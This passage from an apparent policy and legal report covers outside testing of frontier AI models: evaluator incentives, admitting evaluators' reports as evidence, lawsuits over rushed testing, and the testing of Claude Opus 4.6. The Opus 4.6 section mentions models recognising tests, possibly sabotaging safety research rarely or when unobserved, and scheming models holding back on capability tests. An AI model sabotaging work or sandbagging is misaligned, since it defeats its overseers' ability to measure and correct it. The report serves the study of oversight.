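A list of donors may not reveal such a deal, because a developer that commissions a benchmark is a customer rather than a donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, for example, lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. It is therefore better to ask an evaluator whether the developer paid for anything, and whether any contract limits what the evaluator can disclose about the deal.

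### Two opposite biases

An evaluator that wants to keep working with a developer may soften its caveats. If it publishes a blunt caveat anyway, it was probably sure of its evidence, because it risked losing future work.

An evaluator that mainly wants to protect its reputation worries instead about reporting that a model is weak shortly before somebody else shows that it is dangerous. It can guard against this by warning in every report that the model might do better with more effort. The warning has almost no downside for the evaluator, and a reader learns little from it.

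The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. As before, the starting probability that the test missed a material amount of capability is 30%. All three evaluators can publish the same sentence, "we used only simple scaffolds and expect higher performance".

| Evaluator | Publishes the caveat if the test missed that much | Publishes it if the test did not | Probability of missed capability with the caveat | Probability without it |
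|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 10% | About 68% | About 19% |
| Wants future work | 30% | 2% | About 87% | About 23% |
| Protects its reputation | 95% | 85% | About 32% | About 13% |

The same caveat about limited time and access raises the probability of under-elicitation to 87% when it comes from one evaluator and barely changes it when it comes from another. The last column shows the reverse pattern for a missing caveat. Its absence is good evidence that the test went well if the evaluator hedges nearly everything, but weaker evidence if the evaluator wants more work from the developer.

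As with a developer's deletions, the result depends on which caveats the evaluator leaves out. The 87% figure holds if the evaluator keeps 60% of the sound caveats and only 20% of the mistaken ones. If those shares were reversed, a published caveat would raise the probability to only about 42%.

#### Working out which bias an evaluator has

The evaluator's other reports are the best guide to whether its ties to a developer affected what it said about limited time and access. A caveat that appears in every report is probably a hedge. Comparing reports on developers that cooperated with reports on developers that had no involvement also helps, because an evaluator has no access to lose when the developer isn't involved. METR was as frank about its simple scaffolds for o3, which it tested in partnership with OpenAI, as about its brief work on the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it tested without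 the companies. Two reports are a tiny sample, but they show no obvious sign that METR went easier on its partner.

A company that sells testing can profit from saying it needed more time. That is true of many tests, but it is also an argument for a larger contract. An evaluator funded by donations from people worried about AI may likewise attract support by finding reasons to worry. A developer accused on the basis of a vague caveat will raise both points. A reader can address them by checking whether the evaluator gave details, such as the number of attempts or the faults it had no time to repair, because those are much harder to invent than a general wish for more time.

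### What pollution audits in Gujarat showed

The best experimental evidence about auditors' incentives comes from a two-year study of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required the plants to have yearly environmental audits, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

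The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a different system, which changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

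The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system to compare those auditors' reports with the actual pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to see more accurate reports.

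#### What carries over to AI testing

The Gujarat auditors knowingly reported false readings. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, but commercial pressure could directly cause under-elicitation even if every number in the report is accurate. An evaluator can use an ordinary scaffold, stop after a few attempts and report the low score it gets. Repeating the test with the same set-up would not reveal the under-elicitation.

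The experiment applies most clearly to evaluators that a developer both selects and pays. METR takes no fee, but the developer still chooses whether to invite it, and the conflict of interest in Gujarat came from firms choosing their auditors as well as paying them. Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder for AI because very few organisations can test whether a model helps with virology, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney.

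Repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests on the same checkpoint and be allowed to improve the scaffold. This is simpler in one respect than checking a factory, because a plant's emissions change from day to day and a saved model stays the same. The developer would have to keep the tested checkpoint available.

The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the experiment does not show that central payment alone would have worked. Anyone who cites the study in favour of pooled funding should also argue for the repeat measurements.

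### Gyges's criticism of METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss.

#### Social ties

Gyges starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that if METR were an accounting firm, independence rules would probably force it to turn down work on Anthropic.

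METR's sentence leaves out how close the ties are and whether the people who have them worked on evaluations of their friends' employers, both of which a court would want to know. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would settle much of the argument at little cost.

#### Money

Gyges criticises the free tokens as a form of payment worth millions of dollars, although nobody suggests that METR resells them. Gyges also traces donations to METR back to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

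Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but concedes there is no proof. METR describes its ban on donations as covering employees of frontier companies and does not mention investors, so Gyges has found a gap. Still, a funder two steps away has much less influence over an evaluator's caveats than a developer that pays the evaluator or decides whether to invite it back.

#### Staff and authority

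Gyges says METR has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a few METR employees work directly on evaluations. METR lists 25 technical staff, and the November assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half people. That is enough people to run a test and report honestly how long it took, though far too few to supervise a company of Anthropic's size.

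Gyges also contrasts bank supervisors with METR employees, who earn "non-profit salaries". METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should make staff less eager to please a future employer. But developers can also offer shares, which may be worth much more than base pay.

Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access and METR has no way to punish Anthropic. METR itself said its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was not formal oversight.

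#### METR's record and its own account

METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority". It says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, and the sentence about social ties is one such disclosure.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic also counts in METR's favour. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the company's February report, and in November, after Gyges's article, METR published its finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews relied on non-public material that Anthropic had chosen to share.

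These findings are good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. They do not show how METR would behave if it disagreed about the risk itself, because in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An evaluator has less to lose by telling a developer that its argument is weak than by telling the public that the developer's model is too dangerous to release.

If Gyges is right that METR is too friendly with Anthropic, METR's caveats about Anthropic's testing become more credible, because METR published them in spite of that friendship, while its reassurances become less credible. Anthropic would therefore gain little by quoting Gyges to discredit a METR caveat, but an enforcer could reasonably quote Gyges to challenge a METR conclusion that Anthropic relied on.

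### Independence rules and pooled funding

The simplest reform is disclosure, and Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit roles in either direction. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which handle fees in opposite ways, contributed to the proposal. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models but do not require auditors to work for free.

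Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves, including AEF-1, which METR says it contributed to. If an evaluator publicly supports a standard that sets conditions for independence, a lawyer can check the evaluator's contract with the developer against those conditions. If the contract falls short, the evaluator would have to explain the difference under questioning, though the shortfall would not make its caveats false.

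Lawmakers are also starting to define independence, but their definitions differ. Illinois's audit law concerns financial independence from the developer, while an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for organisations that demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A strict reading of the Ohio bill could exclude an evaluator that accepts free tokens from several developers. Connecticut went further in May 2026 with a pilot programme that lets the state itself select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards the state has set.

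#### How a pool would work

Under pooled funding, developers would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would select the evaluator, set the fee and pay it. Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting the money, allocating it, choosing qualified evaluators and paying them as separate design problems, and they look for an arrangement that does not burden taxpayers.

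Choosing the evaluator is the most important of these. If Anthropic paid into a pool but could still pick Accenture for every test, Accenture would have nearly as much reason to keep Anthropic happy as it has now. The body that runs the pool should also decide how long the test lasts. Otherwise a developer could accept an evaluator it did not choose and then give it only four days for the test.

Each contribution should follow a fixed formula, such as a share of revenue. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one of them might supply a third of the money, and a voluntary contribution of that size would give it influence over the whole pool. METR already receives donations from pooled philanthropic funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, but those don't remove the developer's influence, because the developer still decides whether METR gets access.

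The money appears to be available. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, almost 12 times METR's share of the 2024 Audacious grant. Qualified people are scarcer. If only two teams can run a demanding biology test, the pool can't choose freely between them, and each team knows the same few developers will need its work again.

An evaluator paid from a pool would still depend on the developer's cooperation during the test. The developer's staff would set up the API, answer questions and explain faults, and could do this quickly or slowly. But the evaluator could at least report slow cooperation without risking its next contract.

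## Getting the report and the records behind it into evidence

An enforcer can open an investigation based on a caveat in a blog post. Proving a case in a US court is harder, because the evaluator wrote the caveat outside court, so the judge may refuse to consider it.

A suit by California's attorney general under SB 53 would normally go to state court, where the California Evidence Code applies. The Federal Rules of Evidence would apply in federal court, for example if the Federal Trade Commission sued. The two sets of rules are similar, but California's are stricter on several points that affect evaluators' reports.

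### When a caveat is hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current hearing and offered to prove that it is true (federal Rule 801; California section 1200). Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. METR's statement that it tested o3 only with simple scaffolds is hearsay if an enforcer offers the report to prove that the scaffolds were simple.

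The same statement is not hearsay if the enforcer offers it only to prove that the developer was warned, because it then doesn't matter whether METR was right. That may be enough for much of a case about a misleading description or a missing safety margin. The enforcer still has to prove that the developer received the warning in time. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI recorded that they shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release, but an enforcer would need the findings themselves to know whether they included the caveats.

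If the enforcer quotes one sentence, the developer can ask the court to admit the rest of the passage (Rule 106; section 356). An enforcer who offers METR's remark that it could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities should expect the court to hear METR's reassuring conclusion too.

### Ways around the hearsay rule

#### The developer's own statements

A party cannot use the hearsay rule to keep out its own statements (Rule 801(d)(2); section 1220), so system cards are the easiest documents to use against the developers that publish them. OpenAI's own statements include its report that METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days" and its remark that its hacking scores for GPT-5 were probably lower bounds.

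An evaluator's sentence printed in a system card is less certain to count as the developer's statement. It does count if the developer showed that it adopted the sentence or believed it to be true (Rule 801(d)(2)(B); section 1221). The developer can reply that it was only reporting the evaluator's opinion. That reply is weaker if the developer edited the text, as Anthropic had the right to do with METR's summary on Opus 5.5, or cited the evaluation to support its own conclusion. The reply is strong for a caveat that appears only in the evaluator's report, such as the one OpenAI left out of its o3 summary.

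Emails from the developer's staff are easier to use in federal court than in California state court. The federal rule covers anything employees said, while still employed, about matters within the scope of their jobs. California requires the company to have authorised the person to speak for it on the subject, and its courts usually look for someone in a senior role. An engineer's message that "METR needs another week" might have to be proved another way in California, such as through the engineer's own testimony.

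#### Business records

Courts admit records that an organisation, including a non-profit, makes routinely, at or near the time of the events, if the circumstances suggest the records are trustworthy (Rule 803(6); section 1271). A custodian of the records can explain how the organisation keeps them, so the person who made each entry need not testify.

The federal business records exception covers opinions as well as events, while California's covers only an "act, condition, or event". Even under the federal exception, a judge may require an opinion to meet the rules for experts. A METR log showing when access began could be admitted under either rule, but METR's prediction of higher performance would probably not be admitted under California's. A report written for publication weeks after the test is also a weaker business record than the notes and logs behind it.

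#### Public records

Reports by government evaluators have their own hearsay exception. In a civil case, Rule 803(8) admits factual findings from a legally authorised investigation unless the developer shows that they are untrustworthy. The US Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that such findings can include opinions and conclusions. Section 1280 of California's Evidence Code covers only records of acts, conditions and events, but it applies to foreign public employees, so the UK institute's records could qualify.

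The o1 report contains both records of events and opinions. It records that the American institute gave each model ten attempts at 40 hacking tasks and ended an attempt after 100 messages. It also includes the opinions of experts from the institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who read transcripts and assessed how realistic the tasks were. The federal rule might admit those opinions, but California's probably would not.

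OpenAI could object that a voluntary test is not an "investigation", or that the institutes called their findings preliminary. Some federal courts have excluded interim staff reports because the agency had not yet adopted them as its findings. The second objection looks weak here, since the institutes published the report as their own and did not use "preliminary" to mean a draft. A stronger objection is that the report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1", which limits what it can prove about the model OpenAI released.

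#### Testimony from the evaluator

The simplest solution is to call the person who ran the test as a witness. The tester can describe from memory the scaffold, the faults and the missed reruns, and can explain a vague phrase such as "a limited period". The developer can cross-examine the tester.

METR is based in Berkeley, so a California court can order its local staff to testify. To get evidence from witnesses in London, the court would usually have to send a request under the Hague Evidence Convention, and English courts will order a witness to produce specific documents but not to search for everything relevant. CAISI staff need the Commerce Department's permission to testify about their work, and a state court generally cannot compel them to testify without it, so the enforcer may get only the written report for government tests.

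### Why "we expect higher performance" is opinion

METR's expectation that o3 could perform better is a prediction based on specialist knowledge. Nobody observed the higher performance, so no witness can testify to it as a fact. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert opinion must show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. California Evidence Code sections 801 and 802 also require a proper basis, and the state's Supreme Court told judges in *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012) to exclude speculative expert opinions.

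A tester's experience might be enough to support a modest prediction. To say how much capability the test missed, an expert would need the transcripts and preferably the same checkpoint. Suppose a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, and the expert finds that broken tools caused 12 of the 40 failures. The expert repairs the tools and reruns those 12 tasks, and the model solves seven. The corrected score is

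(60 + 7) / 100 = 67%.

With only twelve reruns, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on such tasks is wide, from about 28% to 85%, which puts the corrected score between about 63% and 70%. If the developer's threshold was 65%, the faults may well have hidden that the model had crossed it. If the threshold was 75%, repairing the tools would not have changed the developer's decision, even though the evaluator's prediction was right.

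The expert should also rerun some of the tasks that the model failed for reasons unrelated to the tools. A model sometimes succeeds on a second attempt by luck, and if the expert reran only the tasks affected by faulty tools, all of those lucky successes would be attributed to the repairs.

Published error bars cannot replace this work. US AISI and UK AISI warned that the error bars on their o1 results do not account for how much a different agent design could have changed those results. A developer therefore cannot use narrow error bars to show that a better agent design would have made no difference.

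California adds two difficulties. Its courts require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted by the relevant scientists, and a developer could argue that time horizons do not yet qualify. METR's failure to settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would support that argument. *People v. Sanchez* (2016) also bars experts from presenting case-specific facts from a report as true unless other evidence proves them. An enforcer who wants an outside expert to present METR's caveat as fact would therefore still need METR's records or a METR witness.

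### Records worth obtaining

| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Developer | First and last use, checkpoint, rate limits and outages |
| Messages about deadlines | Both | Whether the evaluator asked for more time, and who decided |
| Refused requests | Both | What access the evaluator wanted, and the developer's reason at the time |
| Drafts and comments | Both | Who added, softened or removed a caveat, and when the developer read it |
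| Run transcripts | Usually the evaluator | Whether failures came from the model or the set-up |
| Internal test results | Developer | Whether the developer had already measured the missing capability |
| Private versions of public reports | Developer, sometimes the evaluator | What the developer believed but did not publish |

A refused request may be the most useful of these. If an evaluator asked for five more days to repair its tools and the developer refused because of the launch date, the enforcer has proof of the shortage, the reason and the developer's knowledge in a single exchange. The developer's reply may instead give a good reason, such as security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including model theft and stolen credentials. Google supported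 the project, but the risks are real. A developer that recorded a specific risk at the time is in a better position than one whose lawyers first raise it later.

Private versions of reports can reveal doubts that the public versions omit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with the private version that METR saw. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate of just under two but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate, so the omission isn't proof of deception, but readers of the public report alone could not have discovered it.

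Access logs and transcripts are less open to hearsay objections than emails, because hearsay rules apply to statements by people. California's Supreme Court held in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) that a machine's automatic output is not hearsay. The same reasoning should cover an automatic access log and probably a model's output during a test. A witness still has to show that the system recorded the data accurately.

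Hurel and colleagues recommend controls based on principles including data minimisation and time-limited access, and an evaluator that follows them may keep few of these records after the test. An enforcer should therefore write to both organisations early and ask them to preserve the records and the tested checkpoint.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluator does not defeat a subpoena. Such contracts often allow disclosure that the law requires, usually after the evaluator notifies the developer, who then has time to object. A court can order disclosure even if the contract has no such exception. California's attorney general can also issue investigative subpoenas before filing a suit. State law makes it a crime for investigators to reveal confidential business information they obtain this way, with exceptions such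 as testimony in court.

The developer can claim California's trade secret privilege (section 1060), but the privilege does not apply where it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The developer must first prove that the information is a trade secret. The enforcer must then show specifically why it needs the information. A request for "all documents about the evaluation" would probably not meet that requirement. A request for the results of one test run on one checkpoint before the release date has a much better chance.

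Judges usually settle these disputes with a protective order that limits who can see the material. The order might let only outside lawyers and approved experts read the details of a training method, require them to do so on a computer without internet access, and keep those details out of the public court file.

In these cases the evaluator also has secrets to protect from the developer. If OpenAI's researchers saw METR's private tasks or SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI could train future models on them, deliberately or not, and the tests would no longer reliably measure what those models can do. Some transcripts may contain working exploits or dangerous laboratory advice. The order should therefore also keep the evaluator's test material away from the developer's research staff.

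Evaluators' staff can sometimes come forward without a subpoena. Federal law protects individuals from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection does not expressly cover breach-of-contract claims, so staff would be wise to speak to a lawyer first.

### Evidence in the EU

The European Commission and the EU courts have no general rule against hearsay. Under the courts' case law, any kind of evidence can count, depending on its reliability. In *Salzgitter Mannesmann v Commission* (2007), a cartel case, the Court of Justice applied this principle when a company objected to a document whose source the Commission would not name.

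The Commission could therefore cite METR's prediction about o3 directly. Its weight would depend on who wrote it, when, for whom and on what basis. EU courts tend to give more weight to documents written at the time of the events, before anyone expected a dispute, so an email from the third day of testing could count for more than a polished report from the following month.

Although evidence is easier to admit, the Commission must still prove an infringement with evidence that is precise and consistent enough when taken together, and in a case about fines the company gets the benefit of any doubt. If the developer produces internal results that could explain away the evaluators' caveat, the Commission has to address them. When the courts review a technical judgement, they also check whether the Commission considered all the relevant information, so a decision that relied on a caveat without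 obtaining the developer's own tests would be vulnerable.

The AI Office can request those tests under Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers the technical documents that a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess its compliance. Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A formal request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. These requests go to the model's provider, and Article 91 does not mention evaluators, so if METR has records that the provider lacks, the AI Office may have to rely on METR's cooperation.

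Case law from competition investigations would probably shape how far the requests can go:

- The Commission can demand facts and existing documents, but it cannot force a company to admit an infringement (*Orkem*, 1989). "On which dates did METR have access?" is a proper question. "Why did you give METR too little time?" invites an objection.
- Advice from independent European lawyers is protected, but advice from a company's own in-house lawyers is not (*Akzo Nobel*, 2010). An in-house lawyer's email about shortening a test might therefore be privileged in California and available to the Commission.

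Because the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, confidentiality doesn't justify refusing to answer its questions. Confidentiality is also a limited obstacle because most of the secrets in an evaluator's file belong to the company under investigation, which already knows them.

### The UK committee's request for METR's full report

A British parliamentary committee has already tried to obtain the full text of METR's heavily redacted November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. That assessment does not concern under-elicitation, but a dispute over access to evidence that did would be much the same.

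On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report or the redacted material in some other form. He also asked for the basis of each redaction and set a deadline of 4 December. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the redacted material included indicators of algorithmic progress, analyses of what might slow development, and projections of future models' results. Anthropic had received the unredacted text on 22 October, two weeks before METR published the redacted version.

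Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redactions covered commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. She gave that one reason for all the redactions instead of explaining each. She also wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but wrote that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. As of 5 December, Anthropic does not appear to have answered.

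Byrne's second request is harder to refuse, because Anthropic's stated worry was that competitors would benefit, and a confidential copy would reach them only if it leaked. Commons committees can formally order people in the UK to produce documents, but Parliament has little practical power to punish a refusal. Courts and the European Commission have more power because they can impose financial penalties.

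White wrote in her letter, on Anthropic's behalf, that "We broadly agree with the report's conclusions." In an American lawsuit, a litigant could argue that Anthropic thereby adopted METR's conclusions, so the hearsay rule would not exclude them. Anthropic would answer that "broadly" leaves it free to dispute any particular finding, and White did not endorse METR's evidence.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and other lawsuits about short testing

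The closest litigation so far concerns OpenAI's own testing. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to PPC Land, they say the earlier launch, on 13 May 2024, cut months of planned safety evaluation to seven days.

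The *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. It also targets unnamed employees who allegedly took part in "compressed safety testing" and unnamed investors who allegedly pressed for the early launch. OpenAI has denied liability.

The Raines' complaint is about how ChatGPT treated a vulnerable user, not about a dangerous capability that testers missed, and they do not rely on an outside evaluator's caveat. They have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of their son's death, while an attorney general suing for penalties under SB 53 would not have to prove that anyone was hurt.

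The Raines' argument that testing was too short also fits poorly with their allegation that, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep the user talking. If OpenAI chose that behaviour, another month of testing might have changed nothing. Plaintiffs can argue both theories. An enforcer in a capability case would face the same choice between arguing that the developer did not know what its model could do and arguing that it knew and released the model anyway.

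#### Using a later system card

The Raines come closest to using a published caveat when they cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. Tech Policy Press quotes their argument that the card "suggests" OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although people held long conversations with it. OpenAI wrote the card, so the hearsay rule should not keep it out. But the Raines have to persuade the court to infer how OpenAI tested GPT-4o from a document about a later model.

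The Raines may not be able to use OpenAI's newer tests to show that the old ones were inadequate. Courts do not admit evidence of later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence (Rule 407; section 1151), because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. California does not apply its rule to strict liability claims, which the Raines also bring. An enforcer would have a similar problem if it tried to prove that giving an evaluator ten days was negligent by showing that the developer gave the next one 20.

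#### An unnamed employee

Two complaints from June 2026, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeat the allegation that OpenAI compressed months of testing into one week. The Lines complaint quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

That is a striking admission, but a complaint is not evidence, so a court could not admit the quotation merely because it appears there. If it came through a journalist, there are at least two layers of hearsay, the employee's statement and the journalist's account of it, and each needs its own exception. The federal rule on employees' statements might cover the first if the plaintiffs could show who spoke, what job the person held and that the person still worked at OpenAI at the time. In California they would also need to show that OpenAI had authorised the person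 to speak on the subject. They would do better to identify the employee and take sworn testimony. The anonymous accounts in the *Financial Times* of OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 have the same weakness.

#### State lawsuits and the stage they have reached

States have begun to make related claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing, and their complaints share long identical passages. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims, and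 they could reach different conclusions about the same document.

Private suits are multiplying too. On 1 December, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI. No court appears to have decided, in *Raine* or any of the others, whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o for too short a time. If one reaches trial, the plaintiffs will need the internal test dates and results for GPT-4o, and the judge's rulings on those records would be the first real guide to how a US court treats evidence of a rushed test.

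## A worked assessment: the outside testing of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks it second among the 156 models Epoch AI tracked at the time. The model is a good test case because Anthropic published unusually specific information about the outside testing, and METR later reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports on it. Public documents do not show that Anthropic broke any rule, but they are detailed enough to show what an enforcer would still need to find out.

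### Building the timeline

Anthropic's system card gives most of the dates before the release, and METR's reviews give most of the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January | Apollo Research receives an early checkpoint |
| 26 January | Apollo receives a second checkpoint |
| Dates not given | The UK AI Security Institute tests an early snapshot for three working days; CAISI has a one-week window |
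| 5 February | Anthropic releases the model and its system card |
| 10 February | Anthropic publishes its Sabotage Risk Report on the model |
| 11 February | METR starts reviewing the sabotage report |
| 6 March | METR starts reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's wider February Risk Report |
| 27 April | METR sends Anthropic two versions of that second review |
| May | METR publishes the second review |

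Apollo first had access on Saturday 24 January, which left at most eight weekdays for testing before the day of release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than the time between first access and release.

Anthropic mentions CAISI's one-week window twice, once for biology and once for hacking, and doesn't say whether both were the same week. If they were, CAISI's staff had to split five working days between the two subjects.

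### What the outside evaluators tested

#### The UK institute

The UK institute tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally, and found no sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for its two predecessors. It was also better than they were at recognising tests. The 80% success rate mentioned earlier is how often it could tell which of two conversations was the evaluation, where guessing would give 50%.

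The institute warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident it would go unnoticed. Neither limit is mainly due to the test lasting only three days, since a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 interactions would probably pass a three-week test too.

Testing an early snapshot can substantially understate what a later version can do. In later work on another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that a newer checkpoint completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. For Opus 4.6, however, AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

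#### CAISI

CAISI is the only outside group whose tests of dangerous capabilities the system card describes. In biology, it tested whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to experts. Anthropic did not publish the results. To test hacking, CAISI gave the model hundreds of challenges to solve alone and also had it assist human specialists. This work uncovered new vulnerabilities in real software.

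Anthropic adds that CAISI's analyses used "tens of millions of tokens", which could be the budget for each attempt or the total for all of them. That would be a generous budget for one attempt, but as a total, even 90 million tokens spread over 200 challenges would allow only 450,000 each. The difference matters because AISI found that recent models can make good use of much larger budgets in hacking tests. An enforcer would need only one line from CAISI's records to find out which it was.

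#### Apollo Research

Apollo gave no formal assessment. In a summary written jointly with Anthropic, it reported seeing no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but said that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test that the model has detected is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo expected that learning much more would take substantial new experiments and a significant amount of time, and decided to stop. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment, which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.

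The UK institute, by contrast, saw such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions. Both findings can be right, because the evaluators used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints. But they suggest that the difficulty lay partly in Apollo's existing tests. More days of running those tests would not have fixed this, because Apollo needed time to build new ones.

Apollo mainly studies what a model is inclined to do. A full assessment might have found that Opus 4.6 deceives its users, but it would have provided little evidence about whether the model can help design a virus. Apollo's decision is therefore not evidence that anyone under-elicited a dangerous capability. It is indirectly relevant, because a model inclined to scheme might also hold back on capability tests, and Apollo could have helped check for that.

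### Comparing the windows with the EU's 20 business days

The UK institute's three days are 15% of the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. CAISI's week is 25%, and Apollo's eight weekdays would be 40% if it had used them all.

Anthropic had signed the Code, and the AI Act's duties for the most capable models already applied in February 2026, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Opus 4.6 came out too late for the extra year that older models received, so the Commission can now ask about it. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a developer for testing done six months before those powers began, and no decision has yet settled it.

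The Code's exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one would be hard to apply to Claude Opus 4.6. The obvious comparison is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about the same in some biology tests. But Opus 4.6 solved 93% of a set of public hacking challenges on the average attempt, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic wrote that the new model's cyber abilities had meaningfully improved. The exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator would also be hard to apply, since Anthropic found three organisations willing to start.

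A better argument for Anthropic is that some of the work needed less than 20 days. The UK institute compared Opus 4.6 with two earlier models on its own set of tasks, and repeating an existing test takes less time than designing one. This argument does not apply to Apollo, which stopped because it would have had to design new experiments.

The Code also treats each major risk separately. Anthropic's summary of third-party assessments lists work by CAISI and the UK institute on weapons, hacking, misalignment and the model's safeguards. Harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that signatories must assess, is not on the list. Anthropic may have covered it in the confidential report that signatories send to the AI Office.

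California's SB 53 was also in force on the release date, but giving an evaluator three working days would not breach it unless Anthropic had promised more or described the testing misleadingly.

### How Anthropic justified the release

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed either of two thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first, CBRN-4, is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The second, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The policy set no formal threshold for hacking.

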